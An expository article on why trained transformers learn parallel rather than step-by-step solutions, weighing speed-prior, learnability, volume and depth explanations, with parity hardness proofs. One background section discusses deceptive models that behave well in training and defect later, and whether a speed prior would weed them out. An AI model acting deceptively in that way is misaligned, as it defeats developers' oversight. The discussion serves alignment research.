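# Learnability by gradient descent as a rival explanation of apparent speed preferences in neural networks

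## Background: two ways to solve one problem, and four explanations of the choice

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a string of symbols into an output such as a prediction. Each of its layers takes the previous layer's outputs, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a separate list of numbers for every position in its input. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of what the other positions hold, and then a small ordinary network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Each layer processes all positions at once, so a result computed at one position in layer 3 is not available to other positions until layer 4.

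Gradient descent sets the network's weights, which start at random values. The algorithm measures the network's error on some examples (the loss), calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that loss, makes all the changes together, and repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers don't specify which method the network should use to solve the problem, so they have to examine the trained network's internals to find out.

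When a problem's steps seem to need doing in order, researchers often find that a trained network instead reaches the answer in a few stages of wide, simultaneous computation. Some read this as a sign that training favors computation that runs fast. Others think that step-by-step methods are hard to learn by gradient descent, however fast they would run. The two sides can agree on what the trained network looks like but disagree on why it came out that way, and so on what would happen if the training changed.

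### The parity of eight bits

The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. One way to find the parity of 1,0,1,1,0,1,0,0 is to keep a running bit that starts at 0 and flips at every one. Its values after the eight inputs are 1,1,0,1,1,0,0,0, so the parity is 0. The other way is to count the ones, which gives 4, and take the remainder after division by 2, which is also 0.

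The running bit is a *step-by-step solution*, which carries out the problem's steps one after another, each using the result of the last. Counting is a *parallel solution*, which reaches the answer in far fewer sequential stages than the problem has steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) use the same two methods to introduce their work in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. In their experiments, transformers trained in the ordinary way learned parallel solutions.

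*Serial depth* measures this difference. It is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. The running bit has a serial depth of eight. The depth of counting depends on what is treated as one operation. Liu and colleagues treat a sum over all positions as a single step, which is natural for transformers because attention adds up every position at once. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, let each sum take only two inputs, so adding n numbers needs log₂ n levels. Adding the eight bits in pairs gives 1,2,1,0, then 3,1, then 4. These three levels and the remainder step give counting a depth of four. The gap is much larger for a string of 1,024 bits, where counting has a depth of 11 and the running bit has a depth of 1,024.

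Depth is a meaningful measure only if size is limited. A table with one entry for each of the 256 possible strings also gives the parity of eight bits, with very little depth. Such a table exists for any function, but it doubles in size with every added bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters.

The pairing trick works for parity and for any other computation in which the grouping of the steps does not affect the result. Liu and colleagues show that this includes every finite automaton, meaning any machine that moves among a fixed set of states as it reads its input. Each input symbol acts as a function from states to states, and one can compose these functions in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. A very wide class of sequential problems therefore has an exact parallel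 solution with logarithmic depth.

*Inference compute* is the amount of computation a trained network uses to answer one input, and it is easy to confuse with serial depth. On the eight bits, the running-bit method makes eight updates. Counting, the parallel solution, also takes eight operations: seven additions and one remainder. It is shallower and would finish sooner on hardware that can add several pairs at once, but it uses the same number of operations. In an ordinary transformer the two also take the same time, because every layer runs on every input whether or not it contributes anything. A twelve-layer network that has its answer by layer 2 still runs the other ten layers.

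*Expressivity* refers to whether some setting of a network's weights computes a given function. One transformer layer can express the counting method. Attention with equal weights averages the eight bits to 0.5, which is equivalent to a count of 4, and the MLP turns that average into a remainder. At one update per layer, an eight-layer transformer can express the running bit, but a four-layer one cannot. Fitting two updates into each layer would already make the method partly parallel. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward, needs only one layer to express the running bit.

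*Learnability* is whether training finds weights that compute a given function with a feasible amount of data and time. Expressivity does not guarantee it. A one-layer transformer can express parity, but those that Liu and colleagues trained often did badly on it. Learning theorists have long used parity as a hard case for gradient descent, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) still uses parities of k bits as its standard example of a hard feature.

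### The speed prior

The idea that a learner might favour fast computation predates the transformer and comes from the theory of prediction. A prior is the weighting a predictor gives to hypotheses before it sees data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every computer program as a hypothesis and giving a program of length L bits the weight 2^(−L), so that short programs count most. No computer can calculate the resulting predictions exactly. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) offers a computable alternative that also gives less weight to whatever takes long to compute. It assumes that the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t, a postulate Schmidhuber restates in *The New AI* (2003). Schmidhuber argued that if our universe is a computation drawn from such a prior, a very long future is improbable.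 For example, its chance of reaching a thousand times its present age is at most about one in a thousand.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that Schmidhuber's speed prior gives a program of length L that runs for t steps a weight of about 2^(−2L)/t, and they propose a variant with weight 2^(−L)/t. The two can rank the same programs differently. Suppose a 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps produces the same output as a 15-bit program that takes 10 steps. Solomonoff's weighting gives the shorter program 32 times the weight of the faster one. The variant gives the faster program about 3 times the weight of the shorter one, while Schmidhuber's original gives the shorter program about 10 times the weight of the faster one. Speed priors can therefore trade length against time at different rates, and two people who both invoke "the speed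 prior" may disagree about which of two programs it picks.

The term "speed prior" later moved into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some of this work concerns deceptive models, which behave well during training only as a means to some other end and stop once they can get away with it. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, examines Paul Christiano's conjecture that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. The reasoning is that a deceptive model has to spend time working out whether it is still in training, while a model that just does the task can skip that step. A training process that favoured fast programs would then tend to weed out deceptive ones. In this literature, such a process itself "has a speed prior" (*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, 2022), so a term for a weighting over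 programs came to describe a property of training. If ordinary training already had that property, developers would get some protection against deception without extra effort.

It is hard to say how much protection this gives. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, makes a rough estimate. Suppose a network with 1,000 layers performs at most 10,000 serial steps per input, and the reasoning "I should do well in training so that I can get what I want later" takes ten of them, or about 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith guesses that this extra computation counts against a deceptive model more than its simpler goal counts in its favour, since the simpler goal saves perhaps 0.0001% of the parameters, but adds that both effects could easily be noise. Carlsmith also separates two ways in which speed could matter. Extra reasoning may take resources away from the task and so lower the model's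 score, which requires no special bias in gradient descent. Gradient descent may also favour fast solutions beyond their effect on the score, and only this would be a preference for speed itself.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) lists many reasons for and against relying on a speed prior. "Speed" there can mean the depth of a circuit, its total number of gates, or the average or worst-case running time of a program. The choice of measure matters in the parity example, because the running bit and the count use the same number of operations and differ only in depth. A preference for fewer gates is also a preference for simplicity, since the number of gates is one measure of description length. A strong enough preference for speed alone favours a lookup table that memorises the training data, while a milder one favours unrolled loops. If no training example needs more than six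 rounds of some procedure, the fast solution has exactly six rounds built in and fails on inputs that need a seventh. Real networks fail in much the same way on inputs longer or stranger than those they trained on, which is part of the appeal of explaining their behaviour as a preference for speed.

The objection most relevant to gradient descent appears in both of Hubinger's posts. Suppose the problems are so varied that the fastest way to handle them is to search for a suitable algorithm in each case. The algorithms found this way need not be fast. Because the search has to finish quickly, it will settle on what Hubinger calls the most "reachable" algorithms, the ones easiest for that search to find. This is a concern in the argument about deception because Hubinger expects the reachable algorithms to be simple and thinks simple algorithms are likely to be deceptive. A commenter on *Are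 minimal circuits deceptive?* doubts the premise, arguing that the fastest program would contain the result of the search rather than the search itself. Hubinger replies that for large enough families of problems, such as finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, it is hard to see what would beat searching.

Whoever is right, the distinction also applies to training, because gradient descent is itself a search over algorithms. An algorithm can take little computation to run but be hard to find, or the reverse. This argument does not establish that gradient descent finds parallel algorithms more easily, and anyone who explains parallel solutions by reachability has to show that separately. Hubinger's candidate was simplicity, and by most standards the running bit, which applies one short rule repeatedly, is simpler than a count followed by a remainder.

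### Four explanations of a parallel solution

Suppose a researcher trains a transformer on parity, opens it up and finds it counting. There are at least four explanations on offer.

*Too few layers.* The network may be unable to express the step-by-step solution, for example because it has four layers and the solution needs eight. This explanation concerns only the architecture, and it is strongest when the chain of steps is long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the serial depth of one pass through a transformer grows with the number of layers and only logarithmically with the length of the input, whereas in a recurrent network it grows in proportion to the length. A transformer of fixed size therefore cannot work through sufficiently long inputs one step at a time, unless it can write down intermediate results and read them back. The explanation does not apply to a twelve-layer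 network that counts eight bits.

*Speed preference.* Training may select parallel solutions because they run faster. In an ordinary transformer, however, they don't. As a commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* notes, all networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. The usual loss also has no term for computation, so this explanation needs another mechanism by which the computation a solution uses could affect training. Carlsmith's distinction suggests one. A network with many tasks might do better on the others if parity takes up only one layer and leaves the rest free. That would create pressure to save layers, but the pressure would come from the score on the other tasks and should be absent in a network that learns only parity.

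*Learnability.* Gradient descent may not readily find the step-by-step solution, even where the network has room for it. The eight-bit example shows how this could happen. Suppose a network is trained only on the final answer and has somehow acquired seven of the eight updates. It then outputs the parity of seven bits, which matches the parity of all eight on exactly half of the 256 strings, so it does no better than chance. The parallel solution can improve gradually if the network already weighs all the bits equally, roughly as attention does when its weights are small and random. The rule "even if the number of ones is four, otherwise odd" is right on 198 strings, or 77%. If the rule also gives "even" for two and six ones, it is right on 254. Each added piece lowers the loss, so gradient descent has a signal to follow. This calculation depends on the equal weighting at the start, which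 is a strong assumption. If the network must first learn which bits matter, the parallel route loses its early gains too.

*Training a transformer to compose one step per layer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task of combining up to six symmetries of a triangle, where the order matters and plain counting fails. A step-by-step solution repeatedly uses a table of 36 entries, while the alternative is a single table of 46,656 entries. With the ordinary loss on every symbol, standard transformers always learned the larger table. The post suggests the "optimization landscape" as a suspected cause but does not test it. Someone who favors the speed explanation could reply that the larger table is at least shallow.

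*Volume.* Parallel solutions may occupy more of parameter space, the set of all possible weight settings. If a million settings implement counting for every one that implements the running bit, then almost any procedure that finds a setting that fits the data will find one that counts, whether or not it uses gradient descent. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) give a reason to take this seriously for neural networks in general, which is that accounts based on gradient descent cannot explain why networks trained without gradients also generalise, or why untrained networks with random weights are already biased towards simple functions. The same commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* holds that a circuit's probability under random initial weights matters more than its simplicity or speed.

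Volume and learnability are hard to tell apart in practice because a large region is usually also easy to reach. They differ when a solution occupies a large region but no downhill path leads to it from the usual starting points, or when a long downhill path leads to a small region. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A network might have too few layers for long strings but enough for short ones, and use counting on the short ones because of volume.

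### Two choices that look alike

The running bit and the count give the same answer on all 256 eight-bit strings, so no training example can favour one over the other. The choice between them must therefore depend on the architecture, the starting weights, the path that training takes or the volumes.

The rule that outputs "even" only for counts of two, four and six fails on the string of eight zeros and the string of eight ones. A parallel solution like this, right on only some inputs, is a *heuristic*. When a network learns a heuristic even though an exact solution exists, there is a much more mundane explanation than any of the four, which is that the inputs it gets wrong rarely appeared in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on random strings of 40 bits, in which the number of ones clusters around 20. Fewer than one such string in a thousand has under ten ones or over thirty.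 Their networks did well on counts near 20 and much worse on counts further away. Failing to learn the remainder of 35 adds almost nothing to a network's training loss, so a preference for speed isn't needed to explain the failure.

The two choices are easy to confuse because the word "shortcut" has two meanings. Liu and colleagues use it for any solution with fewer sequential steps than the problem, and their theorems concern exact solutions. Elsewhere in machine learning, a shortcut means relying on a spurious cue, such as recognising a cow by the grass behind it. Trained networks make the distinction harder to draw, because a network that counts exactly on its training strings may act as a heuristic on new ones.

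Evidence about one choice does not automatically apply to the other. Seeing a network pick up a crude heuristic early in training is little evidence of how it would choose between two exact solutions. A proof that gradient descent cannot learn parity is no evidence about that choice either, because both exact solutions compute the same function and the proof rules out both.

### What each explanation predicts

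The explanations lead to different predictions when someone intervenes in training, and the table lists six such interventions. It covers the choice between exact solutions and assumes a network deep enough for either one, except in the "too few layers" column. Some entries depend on details of the set-up.

Intermediate labels are training targets for the steps leading to an answer. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the correct state at every position as a target, and the networks still learned parallel solutions, because each position can count everything before it on its own. Step-by-step behaviour appeared when they had the network write out each state and read it back before producing the next. But each symbol that a network writes and reads back gives it another full pass through the layers, so the result fits the explanation that the network had too few layers as well as it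 fits the learnability explanation. A test that separates the two has to tie the labels to successive layers and keep the depth constant.

Sharing weights means applying the same layer repeatedly, as a looped transformer does. Eight passes through one layer take as much computation as eight separate layers, so a speed preference gives no reason to expect sharing to change which solution a network learns. In the experiment with triangle symmetries, when the loss covered only the final answer, networks with shared weights usually learned the step-by-step solution, while standard networks learned it only partly and unreliably. Sharing did not help when the loss covered every symbol. In the same post, networks that had found the step-by-step solution kept it when training continued under the ordinary loss, which bears on the role of the starting point. These were eight-layer networks on one toy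 task, and the results varied with the random seed.

Sampling without gradients means drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data, which is feasible only for very small networks and problems. Penalizing the computation a network uses when it runs requires a network that can vary that amount. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* (2026) describes a transformer that can do this. It has 12 layers and about 200 million parameters, and each layer learns when to stop repeating itself, up to a limit of three, five or seven rounds. A developer could add a small penalty per round to the loss of such a network.

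| Change to training | Too few layers | Speed preference | Learnability | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add layers | Step-by-step solutions become possible and begin to appear | Parallel solutions remain | Parallel solutions remain | Parallel solutions remain, unless the new layers alter the volumes |
| Give intermediate labels at constant depth | No change | No change, if parallel solutions can also meet the labels | Step-by-step solutions appear | Step-by-step solutions appear only if the labels exclude most parallel settings |
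| Share weights between layers | No change | No change | More step-by-step solutions, if one shared step is easier to find than many separate ones | More step-by-step solutions, if sharing removes mostly parallel settings |
| Start at the step-by-step solution | Impossible until the network has enough layers; then it stays | Training moves to a parallel solution | Training stays at the step-by-step solution | Training stays, or drifts slowly to a parallel solution if it is noisy |
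| Sample weights without gradients | Only parallel solutions until the network has enough layers | The excess of parallel solutions disappears | The excess of parallel solutions disappears | The excess of parallel solutions remains |
| Charge for running cost | No change | Little change, because training already favours low cost | Little change from a random start; a network started at the step-by-step solution now leaves it | The same as for learnability |

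## Experiments in which transformers learn parallel solutions

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to simulate 19 finite automata, including parity. In each automaton, a rule δ gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol: q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t). The network reads T symbols and must output the T states that the automaton passes through.

### Solutions shallower than the problem

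Liu and colleagues call a solution for inputs of length T a shortcut if its depth is o(T), meaning that depth divided by T approaches zero as T grows. Strictly, this definition applies to a series of networks, one for every T, not to a single trained network. Sixteen layers for 100 symbols is a shortcut only in the looser sense that 16 is much less than 100. The definition also includes solutions of exponential width, such as a full lookup table or √T layers that each look up √T steps at once. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width is at most polynomial in T and in the numbers of states and symbols.

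Composing the steps in pairs gives every automaton such a shortcut, even where counting fails. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, at position 1, 2 or 3. Move x swaps the cups at 1 and 2, and move y swaps the cups at 2 and 3. Counting the moves is not enough to find the ball, because a ball at 1 ends at 3 after x then y, but at 2 after y then x. However, one can write each move as a list of where it sends a ball from 1, 2 and 3, so that x is [2,1,3] and y is [1,3,2]. Any two neighbouring lists combine into a single list for both moves, and nobody needs to know where the ball is to combine them. Eight moves take three rounds:

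| Round | Lists |
|---|---|
| Start | x, y, x, y, y, x, x, y |
| 1 | [3,1,2], [3,1,2], [2,3,1], [3,1,2] |
| 2 | [2,3,1], [1,2,3] |
| 3 | [2,3,1] |

The last list sends a ball from 1 to 2. Following the ball one move at a time takes it through positions 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2. This gives the same result but requires eight updates instead of three rounds.

In the transformer version, attention fetches the earlier list and the MLP combines it with the later one, so each round takes one layer. Every position does this in parallel, because the network has to output all eight states. In layer l, each position combines its list with the one held 2^(l−1) places earlier. Position 8 covers moves 7 to 8 after the first layer, 5 to 8 after the second, and 1 to 8 after the third. A sequence of 100 moves takes seven layers.

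Like counting, the method reduces depth but not the total amount of computation. In the eight-step example, the three layers make 17 combinations of pairs of lists (7, 6 and 4), while the step-by-step method makes eight updates of a single position. Even when only the final state matters, a tree needs just one fewer combination than there are steps. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) builds such a tree in a network without attention, with k−1 combinations for k elements in log k layers.

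Some automata can be simulated at a depth that does not grow with T. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car on a circular road with four stations, which at each move either drives to the next station or makes a U-turn. The parity of the U-turns so far gives the car's direction. Its station is the sum of the drives, each counted as +1 or −1 depending on direction, reduced to the remainder after division by 4. A few layers can compute this for any number of moves. For other automata, such as one that tracks the order of five objects under arbitrary rearrangements, constant depth is impossible unless two circuit classes that complexity theorists believe to be different are the same.

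### What training found

These proofs concern what transformers can express. To test whether gradient descent finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-type networks with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols. They drew new sequences throughout training, a few million at most, from more than 10^30 possible ones, so the networks could not have memorised the answers. They scored each network by the share of states it got right on further random sequences. For each of the 19 automata, the best of 20 runs scored above 99% at some depth. The table gives the smallest such depth for five of the automata, along with the median run's score at that depth.

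| Automaton | Layers | Best of 20 runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving left and right on a line of nine places | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | 7 | 100% | 77.2% |
| Even rearrangements of four objects | 10 | 99.1% | 74.1% |
| All rearrangements of four objects | 13 | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| All rearrangements of five objects | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

Training was unstable: runs with different random seeds reached very different accuracies, and in some runs accuracy fell during training. On parity, the best two-layer run scored 99.8% and the median run 83.0%. Liu and colleagues reported the best run because they wanted to know whether gradient descent can find shortcuts at all, not whether it finds them easily.

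Some results suggest that parallel solutions can be hard to learn. Composing moves in pairs takes seven layers for 100 steps, but on all rearrangements of five objects the best seven-layer network got only 32.8% of states right. Part of that gap may be due to expressivity, since the construction uses a slightly deeper MLP than GPT-2 has. Expressivity cannot easily explain the results on even rearrangements (those that an even number of swaps can produce) of four and five objects. Every sequence of moves in the four-object problem is also possible in the five-object problem, so an exact solution to the larger problem would also solve the smaller one. Yet the smaller problem took three more layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that labels drawn from 60 states give the network more information than labels drawn from 12. On three parity counters running side by side, the best score was 100% with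 ten layers but 80.6% with sixteen, although the deeper network can represent any solution the shallower one can.

A shallow network's high score shows that it found a parallel solution, but not which one. Liu and colleagues looked at attention patterns in only a few models and do not claim that the networks follow the constructions in their proofs. The clearest case is movement on a line with a wall at each end, where a four-layer network had some attention heads that added up all the moves so far and others that picked out the most recent visit to a wall. Moves before that visit no longer affect the position. The researchers turned this into a two-layer construction and proved that it works. On the car-like problem, by contrast, they note in slides for a talk that the network they examined was not computing the parity that gives direction.

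In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained or fine-tuned language models to compose rearrangements. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One closely resembles composition in pairs. In the other, the model first computes whether the total rearrangement is even or odd, which rules out some of the answers, and then uses composition in pairs to choose among the rest. So there is good evidence that transformers, including pretrained ones, learn something like the tree in the cup example.

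### Where the learned solutions fail

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 40-bit parity strings in which each bit was a one with probability 0.5, then tested them on strings with more or fewer ones by varying that probability between 0.05 and 0.95. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the probability moved away from 0.5, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at 100%.

The network was less accurate on low counts than on high ones, even though every training string contains low counts near its beginning. It had probably learned to associate low counts with early positions. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts. It also helped on strings longer than 40, both for parity and for matching nested brackets, but the transformers still fell short of the LSTM's perfect score.

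The LSTM also needed fewer labels. The main experiments gave a label at every position, but a further test on strings of length 100 gave each label only with a fixed probability. On all rearrangements of five objects, the transformers became much less accurate as labels became rarer, while the LSTM got everything right at every rate. On parity, the transformers remained accurate. The comparison fits the learnability explanation, but what is learnable depends on the architecture. An LSTM applies one rule at every step by design, so training has to find only that rule, whereas a transformer has to find the whole tree or some substitute for it.

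Liu and colleagues fixed the failures on unusual counts and longer strings by combining a scratchpad with a recency bias, which weakens attention to distant positions. With a scratchpad, a network writes out each state and reads it back, so even a shallow network can work step by step. During training, the correct earlier states appeared between the input symbols. The scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer strings, but with the recency bias added, the transformers matched the LSTM on both kinds of input.

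Of these experiments, only the scratchpad without the recency bias made both kinds of solution available. According to Liu and colleagues, the network can ignore the written states and count as before. If it did, training produced the parallel solution even though the step-by-step one was available. The amount of computation is a poor explanation for this, because the network writes out every state, one pass at a time, whichever method it uses. A simpler explanation is that attention starts out spread over all positions, which suits counting, while the step-by-step rule needs attention to focus on two particular neighbours. However, the main evidence that these networks counted is that they failed on longer strings, and a network that worked step by step might also have failed there if it located the previous state by its position number.

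### Counting minus signs

*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) used a problem that a person would naturally solve step by step. The input is a set of assignments in random order, such as "d=−c; b=−a; c=+b; a=+1", and the network has to give the value of every variable. Following the chain gives a=1, b=−1, c=−1, d=1. The last variable in the chain also has a parallel solution, which is to count the minus signs. There are two here, an even number, so d is 1. The last variable is easy to identify because it is the only one that appears just once.

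Zhang and colleagues trained two 12-layer networks on chains of 12 variables. BERT has separate weights in every layer, while ALBERT repeats one layer's weights, which makes it a looped transformer. When training started from random weights, both networks' accuracy rose on the last variable before it rose on almost all the others. A network that followed the chain would get that variable last. They infer that the networks were "perhaps" counting minus signs, though they did not find the count inside them. *Training a transformer to compose one step per layer* reports the same shortcut in a GPT-style network that had to output only the last variable.

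The networks in the LEGO experiment learned to solve the whole chain, although people sometimes cite the result as if the networks had counted minus signs instead. Counting answers only one of the 12 questions, the value of the last variable, and the networks did not keep using it. Accuracy on that variable later fell, then rose again along with the others, as the networks moved to a method that worked for the whole chain. If training favoured methods that need little computation, it is puzzling that the networks gave up one that worked for the last variable, although interference from the other 11 questions could also explain this.

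The early shortcut still impaired learning. Zhang and colleagues trained some networks with labels for the first five variables and others with labels for those five and the last. The second group did worse on the variables in between, despite having more information. Networks that started from pretrained weights, or from weights set up to imitate pretrained attention patterns, showed no sign of learning the shortcut first. The order in which networks learned the variables therefore depended on their starting weights, even though the problem and the amount of computation per input were the same.

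It is less clear how the networks worked once they could solve the whole chain. A 12-layer network could just solve a chain of 12 by resolving one variable per layer. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to find the layer at which each variable's value became readable. In ALBERT, this layer rose roughly linearly with the variable's position in the chain, as expected from a loop. BERT's pattern was less linear. But networks with fewer than 12 layers could also learn chains of 12, so at least some of them must have resolved several variables per layer. The depth needed also seemed to grow more slowly than the chain.

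Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, repeated the comparison on chains of four. BERT could learn these chains with two layers, given enough attention heads, but ALBERT needed at least four. In six-layer versions, ALBERT's attention went mainly from each assignment to the one before it in the chain, while attention in BERT's later layers concentrated on a single symbol in the first assignment. ALBERT also did well on longer chains, but BERT generally did not. Redman and colleagues interpret these results as a loop in ALBERT and a shortcut in BERT, but say it still has to be shown that the attention patterns cause the answers. If they are right, BERT learned a parallel solution even though it had two more layers than a step-by-step solution needs. Both networks ran all six layers on every input, so neither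 solution was faster.

### Whether these results show a speed preference

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues for the claim that transformers commonly develop shortcut solutions in practice. This fairly describes their results, but their main experiment cannot support the further claim that training preferred these solutions to step-by-step ones.

The networks Liu and colleagues trained could not have learned the step-by-step solution, because it needs one layer per step, and the sequences had 100 steps while the networks had at most 16 layers. Having each layer handle a block of consecutive steps would not have worked either. Sixteen layers would need blocks of up to seven steps, and with the eight input symbols of the five-object problem there are 8^7, or about two million, possible blocks. A table of that size would not fit in these networks, whose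 MLPs were 512 units wide. Any network that scored well therefore had to exploit the structure of the problem in parallel, whatever solution training would have produced in a larger network. All four explanations predict this result, so it cannot favour one of them. The same is true of any transformer of fixed depth on long enough inputs.

Liu and colleagues asked whether training can find shortcuts. They do not argue for a speed preference, and in their slides they list as an open problem which solutions training prefers, even among shortcuts.

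The experiment does not show that gradient descent would find the parallel solutions without a label at every position. With those labels, the network could learn from the first two or three symbols of each string, where the problem is easy, and extend its solution from there. Labeling only the final answer removes that help, and the losses under sparse labels suggest that gradient descent might then fail to find parallel solutions on harder automata.

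A better test would use a network with more layers than the problem has steps. Researchers would first set the weights by hand to confirm that a step-by-step solution fits, since a single step may need more than one layer. The order of the steps should matter, so that the network can't solve the problem by counting, and the chain should be too long for a single lookup table to cover. The training data would label only the final answer. If there are eight steps and each takes one layer, networks with three to seven layers can use only parallel or partly parallel solutions, while those with eight or more can also use step-by-step ones. If step-by-step solutions begin to appear at eight layers, a shortage of layers explains much of the earlier pattern. If they are still rare at sixteen, something other than a shortage of layers is preventing them.

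The researchers could not tell from accuracy alone which solution a network had learned. They would have to change an intermediate state at the layer where a step-by-step solution should hold it, and check whether the answer changes to match. They would also need to repeat this for many random seeds, because the results of Liu and colleagues' runs varied so much. The experiment with triangle symmetries already meets the main requirement, since it gives a network eight layers for six steps.

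## Proofs that parity is hard for gradient descent

A network that can express a function cannot necessarily learn it, and proofs about parity show how large this gap can be. The proofs mostly concern a harder version of the problem, in which the label is the parity of only some of the bits and the learner does not know which. For example, each input might be a random string of 20 bits, labeled with the parity of bits 4, 9 and 17. The learner sees many labeled strings and has to work out which bits determine the label. When the hidden subset contains a small number k of the n bits, the problem is called sparse parity.

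### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

The argument is easier to follow if we write a zero as +1 and a one as −1. The parity of a subset is then the product of its bits, which is +1 for an even number of ones and −1 for an odd number.

The product of two parities is +1 on inputs where they agree and −1 where they differ. For example, the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 times the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4 is x₁x₂x₃ · x₁x₂x₄ = x₃x₄, because the square of any bit is 1. On random inputs, x₃x₄ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its average is zero. The same holds for any two different subsets, since at least one bit belongs to only one of them, and that bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the others are. Any two different parities are therefore uncorrelated and agree on exactly half of all inputs. A learner that guesses the wrong three bits scores 50%, whether two of them are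 correct or none are.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this fact into a limit on how much the gradient can depend on the target. Let p(x) be the network's output on input x and h(x) the correct label. With the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the gradient is

E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)],

where E is an average over all inputs and g(x) lists how quickly the output changes with each weight. The first term is the same for every target. Only the second term depends on the target, and it has one entry per weight, the correlation between h and that weight's entry in g.

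No function can correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with each other. The reason is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions in space, and the squares of an arrow's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most the square of its length. So for each weight j, the squared correlations with all the candidate targets add up to at most E[g_j²]. If there are |H| candidates, the average squared correlation is at most E[g_j²]/|H|. Adding up over all the weights gives

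Var ≤ G²/|H|.

Here Var is the variance of the gradient across targets, which is the average squared distance between one target's gradient and the mean gradient over all targets. G² is the average squared length of g(x). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for common classification losses.

Taking the square root, the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has a size of at most G/√|H|:

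| Hidden subset | Candidates | Target-dependent part of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 bits | 1,140 | at most 3% of G |
| 10 of 20 bits | 184,756 | at most 0.2% of G |
| Any subset of 30 bits | 1,073,741,824 | at most 0.003% of G |

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, which adds sampling noise of roughly G/√B. As a rule of thumb, the noise shrinks to the size of the signal only when the batch has about as many examples as there are candidates. If the candidates are all subsets of 30 bits, this takes about a billion examples per step.

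Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this by training networks on the parity of a random subset of the input bits. The networks had one hidden layer with ten units per input bit, which was wide enough to express any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the inputs got longer, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance in any reasonable time.

Gradient descent with exact gradients might amplify a small signal, so a small signal alone does not prove that training fails. The formal proof that training needs exponentially many steps assumes that each gradient has a small error, which can be far smaller than a computer's rounding error.

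### The cost of learning from averages

The underlying idea comes from Michael Kearns, who in 1998 studied what a learner can do if it never sees individual examples. This *statistical query learner* chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data to within some tolerance τ. Gradient descent with large batches receives similar information, since every entry of a gradient is an average over examples.

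By the same Pythagorean argument, a query can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² candidate parities. The same reply is compatible with all the others, so it may rule out no more than 1/τ² candidates. With a tolerance τ of 0.01, each query may rule out no more than 10,000 candidates, and finding an arbitrary subset of 30 bits can take over 100,000 queries. For k-sparse parity, the number of candidates grows as n^k, and a learner that makes T queries needs T/τ² to be at least of that order, so it can hardly do better than trying the subsets one after another.

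The examples contain enough information to identify the hidden subset. If the subset has 3 of 20 bits, each wrong candidate has an even chance of failing on each new example. After 20 examples, the chance that any of the 1,139 wrong candidates still fits is about one in a thousand. The right one can also be found quickly. Each example gives an equation about remainders after division by 2, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, solves n-bit parity in about n³ operations. It combines individual examples instead of averaging over them, so it is not a statistical query method. It also fails if some of the labels are wrong. Learning sparse parities from noisy labels is thought to be hard for every algorithm, and several cryptographic schemes depend on that.

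### Ordinary training comes near the limit

The n^k bound is a minimum, so gradient descent could have done far worse. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that it comes fairly close to the bound on small problems. They trained 15 types of small network to compute the parity of a hidden subset of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of network, loss, batch size and distribution of starting weights, at least one of the four learning rates they tried gave 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more examples. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with a higher power for larger k, and the growth became steeper on longer strings.

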